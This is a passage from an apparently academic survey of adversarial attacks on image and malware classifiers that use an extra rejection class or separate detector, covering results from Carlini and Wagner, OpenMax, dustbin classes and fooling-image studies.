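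The main training phase then uses either a valid image or an altered version of it, with equal probability. The number of altered pixels is random. The alterations follow the current network's gradients, so the adversarial examples change during training. In the procedure of Grosse and colleagues, all the adversarial examples come from the earlier network.

The test attacker had 100 labelled digits, or 150 labelled images of traffic signs, to train a substitute model, plus some more for validation. With a perturbation of 10 per cent of the maximum, the attacker made an ordinary digit classifier output a chosen wrong digit in 66 per cent of cases. No transferred digit succeeded against the classifier with a NULL class. On a German set of 43 types of traffic sign, the attack's success rate was near zero when it altered a few pixels and below 10 per cent when it altered all of them slightly.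 The defence failed mostly on medium-sized perturbations, which were too large for the network to keep the original label and too small for it to assign NULL.

Accuracy on valid inputs barely changed, rising from 99.35 to 99.46 per cent on digits and falling from 97.77 to 97.37 per cent on signs. Letting the attacker query the classifier made little difference, because most queries with adversarial examples returned NULL and so gave the attacker little information about the boundaries between signs.

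It is not obvious how an attacker should treat those NULL answers. Hosseini and colleagues tried both discarding them and teaching the substitute a NULL class, and the second worked slightly better. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an adaptive black-box attack that leaves NULL answers out of the substitute's training data. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the label is wrong and is not NULL.

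These are good results against a weak attacker. A model trained on a hundred digits is a poor substitute for the target, and Hosseini and colleagues found that more data increases the attack's success rate. They also used fairly simple gradient attacks and did not test an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters.

### A direct attack on the defended network

Carlini and Wagner tested the defence of Grosse and colleagues at all three levels of knowledge, using their smallest-change attack. For a target class t, it solves

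$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty ℓ stops falling once the target leads every other class by κ. After that, the optimiser can reduce the total only by making the change smaller. With κ = 0 the result lies just inside the target class, and a larger κ gives an example that the classifier assigns to the target with more confidence. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. A binary search finds a suitable value.

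The formula also works unchanged for a classifier with an extra class, because the extra logit is one of the z_i. On the line, suppose z_A = −x, z_B = x and z_R = 1, and the attack starts from x = 3 with A as the target and κ = 0. An attacker who does not know about the extra class computes ℓ from A and B alone. This gives ℓ = 2x, which reaches zero at x = 0, in the middle of the rejected band. An attacker who includes the extra logit has ℓ = max(x, 1) + x, which is still 1 at x = 0 and reaches zero only at x = −1, where the band ends. This attack crosses the whole band, after a move of 4. The uninformed attacker can also get through, but only by chance, by choosing a margin κ greater than 2.

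Carlini and Wagner trained the extra class on examples from their own method, then tested the defence on adversarial digits made to fool the original, undefended network. It rejected 98.5 per cent of them and labelled half of the rest correctly. It also caught targeted attacks after training on untargeted ones. But on CIFAR-10, the same kind of training reached a detection rate of 70 per cent only by rejecting 40 per cent of valid images. Grosse and colleagues had not claimed that the defence would work on such photographs, but that rejection rate would make it useless for a task such as recognising road signs, even without an attacker.

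Direct attacks on the defended network succeeded every time, even on digits. The mean distortion on digits, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 to 2.26. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, that is a rise from about 7.3 to 8.1 per cent of the brightness range at each pixel. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose by less than 5 per cent.

For the transfer test, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half and trained one defended network on each half. They gave the attacker all the parameters of one network and tested the resulting examples on the other. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 98 per cent and 5.1 between two undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner say of another defence that people begin to notice the alteration at a distortion of 3.81, so a person might well spot the changes to these digits. But nearly all of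 the distortion is due to the attacker not having the second network's parameters, and the extra class adds only 4 per cent.

Grosse and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of only 6.7 per cent in a similar test, using a substitute model trained on all of the defender's data. The obvious difference between the two tests is the attack method. Grosse and colleagues have since added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that the approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, and that these take more computation.

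### Turning a separate detector into an extra logit

Gong and colleagues trained a separate detector on the same mixture of valid and adversarial images, and left the original classifier unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found it about as good as the extra class against an uninformed attacker, with a detection rate of 98 per cent. To attack it, they used the artificial logit that the first section introduced:

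$$z_{K+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_{j \le K} z_j(x)$$

Here D is the detector's raw score, which is positive when it classifies an input as invalid. If the largest known logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the artificial logit is 12, so the combined classifier rejects the input. If D is −0.25, the artificial logit is 6, so the classifier outputs the known class.

Once the target t leads the known classes, its logit is the maximum in the formula. The gap between the artificial logit and the target is then

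$$(D(x)+1)\,z_t(x) - z_t(x) = D(x)\,z_t(x)$$

When z_t is positive, this gap is zero exactly when the detector's score D is zero. A single objective therefore lets the attack make the target the leading known class and lower D until the detector accepts the image, either in that order or both at once. With this construction, the attack succeeded every time against the detector.

Carlini and Wagner used the same construction against a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. It had caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, even when the attacker did not know about the detector, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent while rejecting 28 per cent of valid images. The table compares the distortions in the tests where the attacker knew about the defence.

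| Defence | Images | Attacker's access | Mean distortion without the defence | Mean distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Digits | All parameters | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector on the image | Digits | All parameters | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | All parameters | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Extra class | Digits | A similar network | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Metzen's detector produces the largest increase in distortion, 34 per cent, but the distortion was very small to begin with, and the altered photographs still look identical to the originals.

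The construction works because the artificial logit changes at about the same rate as the others. If one part of an objective varies by several orders of magnitude while the rest varies by a factor of ten, no single value of c suits both. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with a different detector, which measures how much the network's probabilities vary when random units are switched off. When they used that measure in place of D, the detector still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial digits. The measure came from the probabilities, which can jump from almost zero to almost one, rather than from the logits. They had to replace the combined function with a different objective to defeat the detector.

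Attackers have other ways of handling two models at once. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, a study of malware detection, list three:

- Subtract the detector's score, multiplied by a weight, from the loss that the attack tries to raise. Good weights are hard to find.
- Alternate between steps that fool the classifier and steps that fool the detector.
- Take steps that fool one model in a direction at right angles to the other's gradient, so that to a first approximation progress on one does not undo progress on the other.

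Each of these attacks is also designed to get past the detector. Attacking a classifier with dummy classes requires another objective. An attack such as DAWA has to lower the scores of both the true class and its paired dummy class, because predicting either one gives the correct label.

### Steering around a rejected region

Deep neural rejection is a defence that does not train on adversarial examples, so it isn't designed for a particular attack. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, fit a classifier called a support vector machine to the values inside each of three layers of a trained network. Another support vector machine combines their outputs into one score per known class. They use a type that gives a class a lower score the farther an input lies from that class's training examples. If no score exceeds a threshold θ (theta),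 the system rejects the input. This is the same as adding an extra class with the constant score s₀ = θ, like z_R = 1 on the line.

Sotgiu and colleagues also wrote an attack for it. If y is the true class, the attacker minimises

$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \notin \{0,\,y\}} s_j(x')$$

within the perturbation limit. The objective leaves out the extra class, numbered 0, so the attacker gains nothing by causing a rejection and has to raise the score of a wrong known class. The attack also does not stop at the first change of label but makes the wrong class as strong as the limit allows. Because scores fall away from the training data, the highest score for a wrong class lies near that class's own examples, where the system accepts inputs. In a demonstration with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, the objective leads the attack away from the rejected region and into another class.

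Leaving out the extra logit is safe only if the known scores behave in this way. On the line, the objective for an input that starts in B is 2x, and the attack moves the input as far left as the limit permits. With z_R = 1 and a limit of 4.5, it moves x = 3 to −1.5, which is in A. With z_R = 2|x| − 6 and a limit of 11, it moves x = 4 to −7, past A and into the outer rejected region, although a move of 5 would have reached A. If the extra class's logit can overtake the others again, the attacker should therefore subtract that logit too, as Carlini and Wagner's loss does.

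Sotgiu and colleagues tested the defence on digits and CIFAR-10, with θ set to reject 10 per cent of valid images. Small perturbations increased the rejection rate. Larger ones produced images whose inner-layer representations were indistinguishable from those of valid images of the wrong class, and the defence stopped catching them. It still did better than an undefended network, and slightly better than a version that uses only the last layer. Accuracy on altered images counted rejection as correct.

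Two years later, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), several of whom, including Sotgiu, had designed the defence, showed in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that this kind of evaluation can greatly overstate how well it works. They repeated the original type of attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and measured a robust accuracy of 75 per cent. But the attack stopped while it was still improving, and it sometimes got stuck in the extra class. Its steps were proportional to the gradient, which was too small to be useful in the regions the attack reached.

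Pintor and colleagues exposed the problem by checking the attack on ten images with no perturbation limit. An attack should always succeed under this condition, because it could replace the image with one from another class, but this one failed on all ten. Sotgiu and colleagues had themselves warned that if accuracy stays above zero at very large perturbations, the reason may be a failed attack rather than a working defence.

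Pintor and colleagues then increased the number of steps and changed the objective to keep the attack out of the extra class. Robust accuracy fell from 75 to 3 per cent. The test used 100 images, so the 3 per cent figure is uncertain by a few points, but the drop is far too large to be chance. A standard automated attack reduced robust accuracy to 2 per cent with one loss function and 20 per cent with another. The second loss function was weaker because it divides by a difference between scores, and that difference is close to zero here because inputs far from the training data get similarly low scores for every class.

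### A later test on malware

Li and colleagues included a detector with an extra class in their 2023 comparison of malware detectors. They trained it much as Grosse and colleagues had, on adversarial examples made against an ordinary network, and also had it reject any app that scored above a threshold for the extra class. Its accuracy on unaltered malicious apps from Drebin was 97.02 per cent. This fell to 29.64 per cent under an attack that combines three gradient methods and keeps the best result, even though the attack did not take the extra class into account.

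Three separate detectors, attached to an ordinary network, kept more than 96 per cent accuracy under the same attack. Li and colleagues had trained the extra class on examples from that attack, but they generated those examples against the network before retraining. The test attack used the gradients of the retrained network's loss, so it targeted the network that the defender was using. This probably explains much of the difference from the 98.5 per cent detection rate that Carlini and Wagner measured, since their uninformed attacker also ignored the extra class but used the original network.

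The separate detectors were also vulnerable to mimicry attacks, which alter a malicious app to resemble a harmless one. When the attacker could try imitating 30 harmless apps and keep the best result, accuracy fell to between 10 and 11 per cent for the three detectors and to 12.82 per cent for the extra class.

Li and colleagues propose training the classifier and a separate detector together, using attacks generated to fool the current versions of both. They report an accuracy of at least 81.18 per cent on Drebin under 30 attacks, some of them adaptive. Without an attack, overall accuracy fell from 99.18 to 97.63 per cent, and the share of harmless apps classified as malicious rose from 0.45 to 2.36 per cent. The classifier has no extra class, so the result doesn't establish that the same training would make an extra class effective against attacks. The figures also come from the defence's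 own designers, and a stronger attack could lower them, as one did for deep neural rejection.

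## Does an extra class built without adversarial examples stop attacks?

An extra class trained on adversarial examples mainly catches the kinds of attack that produced them. Several researchers therefore trained the class on other material, such as printed letters, unrelated photographs, scrambled digits and random noise. They hoped that a class covering the space around the valid inputs would catch attacks it hadn't been trained on. It often did when the attacker didn't know about the class. Attackers who knew about it succeeded more often, and the most thorough attack, on a method called OpenMax, succeeded almost every time.

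### The reasoning behind these designs

In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) suggest that "over-generalisation" may be one cause of adversarial examples. An ordinary network divides the whole input space among its known classes, including regions where it has seen no training data, and its decisions there are arbitrary. If adversarial examples lie in those regions, an extra class that covers them should catch the examples, whatever method produced them. An attacker with full access would have to evade the extra class.

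Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tested an added null class in an input space small enough to check on a grid. Each image has three pixels, and valid images contain a two-pixel ramp that goes up or down in brightness. A network trained only on ramps divided the whole cube of possible images between "up" and "down", and parts of the "up" region lay close to real "down" ramps. When Roos replaced half of the training images with random noise labelled "null", the "up" and "down" regions shrank to fit tightly around the real ramps, and the null class took the rest. An attacker could then hardly change the label without turning one kind of ramp into the other.

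Random noise can cover nearly every possible image when the images are tiny. Three pixels with ten brightness levels each give 1,000 combinations, and a few thousand random images will include nearly all of them. Roos calculates that images the size of MNIST digits have more than 10^1888 possibilities, and he trained each of his digit classifiers on about 600,000 null images. The three-pixel test shows what an extra class can do when its training images completely fill the space outside the real classes, but with real images the designer has to guess where in that space attacks will fall.

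### Natural outliers

Abbasi and Gagné trained their extra class, which they call a dustbin, only on natural outliers. For MNIST, they used 10,000 printed letters from A to J. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used 30,000 images from CIFAR-100, leaving out groups such as vehicles that overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes.

The dustbin class worked well on ordinary outliers. Without it, a digit classifier labelled letters as digits with an average confidence of about 86 per cent. With it, the classifier rejected 99.96 per cent of new letters. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a dustbin class rejected 95.4 per cent of new outliers. Accuracy on valid images fell from 99.50 to 99.47 per cent for digits and from 90.5 to 88.6 per cent for CIFAR-10.

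Abbasi and Gagné then tested transferred attacks in which the attacker did not know about the dustbin. They made the adversarial examples on a separate network, using a single step of the fast gradient sign method. The targeted version aimed for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table gives percentages of adversarial examples.

| Images | Attack | Wrong label without dustbin | Rejected with dustbin | Correct label with dustbin | Wrong label with dustbin |
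|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Untargeted | 64.9 | 65.2 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| Digits | Targeted | 80.0 | 95.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 47.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 35.4 | 39.1 | 49.1 | 11.8 |

The dustbin reduced wrong labels in every test, but it also reduced correct ones. The digit classifier labelled 35.1 per cent of the untargeted examples correctly without the dustbin and 19.2 per cent with it. Abbasi and Gagné argue that a classifier should ideally reject some adversarial examples and label others correctly. Their classifier does both, but the dustbin helps only with rejection.

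### Attacks that stop just past a boundary

*Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* describes a wider test by the same group, again with an attacker who did not know about the dustbin. The test adds an iterative gradient attack, Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, and DeepFool, which estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just across it. The group also trained a second dustbin on both natural outliers and blended images.

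They made each blend by averaging a training image with the most similar image from another known class, judging similarity by the values in the network's last hidden layer. They expected the blends to resemble adversarial examples because they thought an adversarial example combines visible features of its true class with faint features of the class it imitates.

The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that received a wrong known label.

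| Attack | Digits: no dustbin | Digits: letters | Digits: letters and blends | CIFAR-10: no dustbin | CIFAR-10: outliers | CIFAR-10: outliers and blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, untargeted | 64.9 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 63.8 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Single step, targeted | 80.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 25.0 |
| Iterative | 83.6 | 42.0 | 0 | 49.7 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepFool | 98.1 | 83.8 | 4.8 | 43.2 | 23.4 | 18.8 |
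| Carlini and Wagner | 77.5 | 66.5 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 21.5 |

When trained on letters alone, the dustbin class rejected only 4.7 per cent of the DeepFool digits. This is probably because letters lie off to one side of the digits, like the rejected region |x| > 6 on the line, while an image that has just crossed from "4" to "9" lies between two digits. Adding blends gave the dustbin class examples between the digits, and it then rejected 89.8 per cent of the DeepFool digits.

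Blends helped much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They lowered the average rate of wrong labels from 31.9 to 24.9 per cent, but accuracy on valid images fell from 88.6 to 86.7 per cent. The iterative attack still produced a wrong label about a third of the time.

The figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack come from only 200 examples per dataset. When the margin κ was zero, the undefended digit classifier correctly labelled 97 per cent of the transferred examples, so the group raised κ to 20 for digits and 10 for photographs. The table therefore partly reflects how well each attack transfers between networks, and it doesn't measure how well the dustbin would withstand an attack designed against its own network.

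A follow-up, *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), recommends outliers spread evenly around all the known classes, because a compact set near one class leaves the space around the others uncovered. McCoyd and Wagner (2018) had a similar aim in *Background Class Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, which added a large, varied class of background images to fill the space around the decision boundaries. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, this helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones.

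### Noise, blends and shuffled digits

Roos compared three kinds of null image on MNIST:

- **Uniform noise** gives every pixel a random brightness.
- **Mixed digits** are the average of two images from different classes.
- **Shuffled digits** are images cut into square tiles and rearranged, with tiles from 1 to 14 pixels wide.

He trained classifiers on each of the seven possible combinations, plus a baseline without null images, and repeated everything 30 times. Except in the baseline, half of the training images were null images. The baseline averaged 99.23 per cent accuracy on valid digits, and the others averaged slightly less, at about 99 per cent.

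For each of 1,000 test digits per run, Roos computed the fast gradient direction on the baseline network, then found the smallest step size ε that made the baseline mislabel the digit. Most of these values were below 0.4, with a peak near 0.2. He then gave the altered digits to the classifiers trained with null images. The attack did not use those classifiers' parameters or the extra class.

Wrong labels fell to almost zero with a good variety of null images. The classifiers rejected most of the altered digits and labelled a few correctly. Roos also varied ε from 0 to 1. Training on noise alone was only slightly better than using no null images. Mixed digits gave good protection up to an ε of about 0.6, and shuffled digits did so from about 0.5 upwards. Classifiers trained on both made almost no errors at any ε.

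Roos offers a geometric explanation. Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, so each digit lies near a corner of the 784-dimensional cube of possible images. A fast gradient step moves the digit along a face of the cube towards another corner. Mixed digits mostly lie on those faces, so they block that path. Shuffled digits lie near corners that do not represent a digit, where very large steps tend to end.

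The best classifiers also rejected nearly every digit altered with an ε above 0.1, including many that people can read easily. They may have learned to reject images with many grey pixels, because an average of two digits contains grey wherever the digits differ, and a fast gradient step turns many black or white pixels grey. If so, an attack that turns a few pixels fully black or white would avoid the cue. The saliency-map attack from the previous section comes close to this, but Roos did not test it. He left realistic photographs and iterative attacks such as PGD to further research.

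### When the attacker has the network

Abbasi and Gagné ran one test with full access to the defended network. They applied the fast gradient method for two steps, with a step size of 0.2 for digits and 0.03 for photographs. They excluded the dustbin from the possible targets of the targeted attack. Examples from the untargeted attack could still land in the dustbin, and they did not count those as successes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

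| Images | Attack | Without dustbin | With dustbin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Untargeted | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Digits | Targeted | 94.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 89.2 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 86.9 | 58.9 |

The targeted attack is partly adaptive because softmax probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the target class also lowers that of the dustbin class. But the attack takes only two steps, which is a weakness.

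Suppose an attacker on the line starts from x = 3 and moves 1.8 to the left at each step. Without an extra class, two steps reach −0.6, which the classifier labels A. If the extra class has the constant logit z_R = 1, the classifier rejects −0.6, but a third step reaches −2.4, which it labels A. A test limited to two steps would therefore show a complete defence, even though the attack succeeds on the third.

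Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rate, but with a larger change to the image. Their test does not show how much larger that change would have to be. Carlini and Wagner ran a full optimisation against an extra class trained on adversarial examples, and the attack always succeeded with only slightly more distortion. Their result does not apply directly here because that class had different training data, but it is a good reason not to treat the success rates after two steps as a limit on what an attacker can do.

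### How OpenMax computes an "unknown" probability

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) use OpenMax to add an extra class to an already trained network without needing outliers. They calculate the extra class's logit from distances. The method relies on an image raising the logits of related classes together. For example, a photograph of a great white shark usually produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs.

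For each known class, the method averages the logits of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. This average has one value per known class and represents the class's typical pattern. The method then measures how far the class's training images lie from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted distribution gives an estimated probability W that a new input is an outlier for that class, and W rises with the input's distance from the average.

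For a new image, the method then works as follows:

1. Rank the known classes by their logits, and calculate W for each of the top α classes. Bendale and Boult use α = 10.
2. Take a share of each of those logits away. The class in place i loses the share r_i = W_i(α − i)/α, so closer matches lose less and the leading class is the most exposed to W.
3. Add up everything taken away, and use the sum as the logit of the "unknown" class.
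4. Apply softmax to all the logits. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

If v_i is the original logit of the class in place i, the new logits are

$$\hat v_i = v_i(1-r_i), \qquad \hat v_{\mathrm{unknown}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha} v_i\, r_i$$

The formula here follows the paper's prose description. The paper's printed algorithm has 1 − W instead of W, which would make the unknown logit fall with distance.

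Suppose the two highest logits are 10 and 4 and the rest are 0. If the image is far from the averages of both leading classes, both values of W are 1. The highest logit then falls from 10 to 1, the second falls from 4 to 0.8, and "unknown" gets the remaining 12.2, so OpenMax rejects the image. If the image is typical of the top class, with a W of 0.1, and the second class's W is still 1, the highest logit falls only to 9.1 and "unknown" gets 4.1. The top class scores higher than "unknown" if its W is below about 0.38.

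OpenMax rescales the known logits, so it can also change their order and switch an input's prediction from one known class to another. This cannot happen when an extra class leaves the known logits fixed.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network with 1,000 known classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 80,000 test images included 50,000 photographs from those classes, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks confidently assign to a known class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3 per cent of the total) than a threshold on the softmax probability, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection.

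They also expected OpenMax to stop many adversarial examples. To escape rejection, an attacker would have to raise the target's logit and also keep the other 999 logits in a pattern typical of that class. In their example, OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network classified it as a scuba diver. After slight blurring, OpenMax accepted the image as a hammerhead with a probability of 79 per cent. They expected OpenMax to miss attacks that moved an image to a similar class, such as from one kind of shark to another. They left adversarial examples out of the main experiments because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose.

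Their paper also proves that OpenMax limits the risk of giving a known label to something far from the training data. The proof uses distance between logits, not pixels. An image that looks nothing like a goldfish but produces typical goldfish logits therefore counts as close to the goldfish class, and the proof doesn't cover it.

### Copying the typical logits

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that produces such images. Boult was also one of the two designers of OpenMax. For an image x with logits v(x) and a target pattern t, the attack reduces

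$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - v(x)\|^2$$

by changing the pixels in small steps. It stops when the classifier outputs the target class, or gives up after 500 steps. Because t can be any set of logits, the attacker can choose the average that OpenMax itself uses for the target class. The attack then satisfies the condition on the other 999 logits directly, and its gradients only need to pass through the network and not through the OpenMax calculation.

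For comparison, they also used a cruder target of 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class. They tested both targets on GoogLeNet, another network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, with and without OpenMax. The 12 starting images were eight photographs, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. They tried to reach every other known class from each image. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in per cent, among the images in each group.

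| Starting images | Softmax, crude target | Softmax, class average | OpenMax, crude target | OpenMax, class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.3–100 | 96.9–100 | 64.5–91.0 | 97.2–100 |
| Patterned images | 99.6–99.9 | 95.0–97.9 | 72.9–81.8 | 94.7–98.2 |
| Random noise | 99.0–99.9 | 95.0–96.1 | 75.3–79.3 | 95.1–95.6 |

With the crude target, OpenMax prevented between 9 and 36 per cent of the attempts on photographs. This target pushes the logits towards extreme values that no real image of the class produces, so OpenMax often classifies the altered image as unknown. When the attacker aimed for the class average instead, OpenMax gave no measurable protection. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two versions of the network in how closely the altered images resembled the originals, with failed attempts counted as no resemblance.

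The photographs also hardly changed. Their average similarity scores with OpenMax and the class-average target were between 0.991 and 0.997, where 1 means identical.

The attack reached nearly all of the 999 possible targets, including very different ones, although Bendale and Boult had expected OpenMax to reject most examples that crossed between distant classes. A colour image of this size has 150,528 adjustable pixel values, or about 150 for each logit, so the number of other logits an attacker must control offers little protection alone. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) concludes that OpenMax is more robust than softmax but does not withstand sophisticated attacks.

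The attacker needs the network and the defender's class averages. Rozsa and colleagues expect that the attacker could instead average a few correctly classified images of the target class and do about as well, but they did not test this.

They also left out the probability threshold in the last step of OpenMax and took the class with the highest probability. One altered photograph of a stingray was classified as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent would have rejected it. But the attack had stopped as soon as the label changed. Further steps would have moved the logits closer to the goldfish average and probably raised the probability. A threshold would therefore mainly force the attacker to change the image more.

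## Can an attacker pass off an unrelated input as a known class?

An attacker can usually pass off an unrelated input as a known class. The attack by Rozsa and colleagues on OpenMax worked even from random noise. An extra class trained only on unaltered outliers often rejects such outliers well, but an attacker who can compute gradients can alter nearly all of them to get past it. Training the class on altered outliers helps considerably, although the benefit depends on which outliers the attacker starts from.

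### A free choice of starting image

An attacker who wants a car to misread a particular stop sign has to start from that sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign where there is none can start from any outlier. If S is the set of images the attacker could use and R′_t is the region of the target class t, the attack is possible whenever

$$\min_{x \in S} d(x, R'_t) \le \varepsilon$$

In the one-dimensional example, the extra logit z_R = 2|x| − 6 makes the classifier reject every input with |x| > 6. With a perturbation limit of 0.5, an attacker can't get an input at x = 50 accepted, but can move one from x = 6.4 to 5.9, where it is classified as B. A defender who tests only outliers near x = 50 would see every attack fail.

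An attacker with a copy of the network can also test thousands of images in private and pick one that works. Even an extra class that rejects 99 per cent of altered outliers leaves one in a hundred to choose from. The rejection rate matters more when something restricts the attacker's choice of image, for example if a billboard has to keep advertising the same shop.

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gives such restrictions as one reason to limit the perturbation. The limit preserves the content the attacker wants to keep, and it also lets researchers measure how close ordinary outliers lie to the known classes. The paper notes that an attacker who starts from random noise, which has no content to preserve, could drop the limit and succeed more often.

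An outlier has no correct label, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Some count any known label, while others count only a label chosen in advance, which is harder for the attacker and gives lower success rates.

### Giving fooling images their own class

An early test of an extra class against this attack appears in work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They produced fooling images of the kind that Bendale and Boult later used to test OpenMax. Their main method was an evolutionary search:

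1. Keep the best image found so far for each known class.
2. Pick one of these images at random and change it slightly at random.
3. Give the new image to the network. If it scores higher for any class than that class's current best image, it takes that image's place.

The search needs the network's confidence scores but not its gradients. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with two ways of encoding an image. The first stored every pixel separately and produced images that looked like television static. The second used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

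On a digit classifier, evolved static and evolved patterns both reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. On AlexNet, a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, the static reached a median of only 21.6 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images with at least 99 per cent confidence. The patterns reached a median of 88.1 per cent after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7 per cent, so a confidence threshold could not have separated the patterns from the photographs without rejecting many of the photographs.

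Nguyen and colleagues' explanation resembles the over-generalisation that Abbasi and Gagné later described. To test whether an extra class would help, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network with a class for fooling images and ran the search again on that network, using only the pattern-generating version of the search.

For digits, they added 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 more in each later round. They count 15 iterations, but that includes the original network, so they retrained 14 times. The table shows a selection of the results for each network from *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015).

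| Network | Fooling images in training | Median confidence of new fooling images (%) | Error on real digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0 | 99.99 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 99.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15 | 0.95 |

The median fell noticeably for the fourth and seventh networks but was back above 97 per cent for the next network both times. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones as easily as before. The extra class therefore gave no lasting protection, though it did little harm to accuracy on real digits.

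The result was different on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as in an average known class, and retrained the classifier once. Its median confidence on new fooling images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, while its error on real photographs stayed at 42.6 per cent. The extra class did not help without the larger share of fooling images.

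Nguyen and colleagues suspect that generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. In a test that supports this, they gave the retrained network 70 pattern images that people had bred on a website to look like recognisable things, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had therefore learned to recognise the generator's style, whether or not the image showed anything. An attacker could switch to another source of images, such as the static or gradient-based images that Nguyen and colleagues also produced. The ImageNet result comes from a single round, and the digit results show that a low figure in one round can rise again in the next.

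Fooling images can transfer between networks too. Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of ImageNet networks that had no extra class and shared an architecture but started from different random parameters. The second network gave 64 per cent of the images the same label as the first. But both networks were at least 99 per cent confident in only 6 per cent of cases, so a strict confidence threshold would stop most transferred images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, about a fifth of the images kept their label.

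### Why robustness near valid inputs does not help

Sehwag and colleagues started from existing outliers and limited the change to each pixel, whereas evolution starts from scratch and may change an image completely. They ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps and counted an attack as successful only if the network output a known class chosen in advance. They mainly attacked networks hardened by adversarial training, which replaces training images with the worst altered versions a short attack can find but keeps the correct labels.

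The table gives success rates in per cent. The perturbation limit was 30 per cent of the pixel range for the digit network and about 3 per cent (8/255) for the CIFAR-10 network. VOC12 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Starting images | Digit network, random target | CIFAR-10 network, random target | CIFAR-10 network, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0 |
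| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 97.2 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| VOC12 | 99.3 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Internet photographs | 95.4 | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 87.9 | 7.1 |

On the defended CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time when they started from noise and 22.9 per cent when they started from valid images. On the digit network, the success rate was at least 95 per cent from every kind of outlier and 1.5 per cent from valid digits. Both kinds of attack always succeeded on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the starting image mattered only when the network had some protection.

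Adversarial training makes the network's output stable around the training images but does not directly affect regions that contain none. Sehwag and colleagues found the same gap in a digit network trained to be provably robust. Attacks succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time with valid digits and 72.1 per cent of the time with ImageNet photographs.

In the last column, where the target was the class that the network considered least likely for the starting image, the success rate from noise fell from 87.9 to 7.1 per cent. Noise therefore lies close to some known classes and far from others. These tests did not allow the attacker to search for a starting image, but an attacker who needs a particular label can look for one that already lies near that class.

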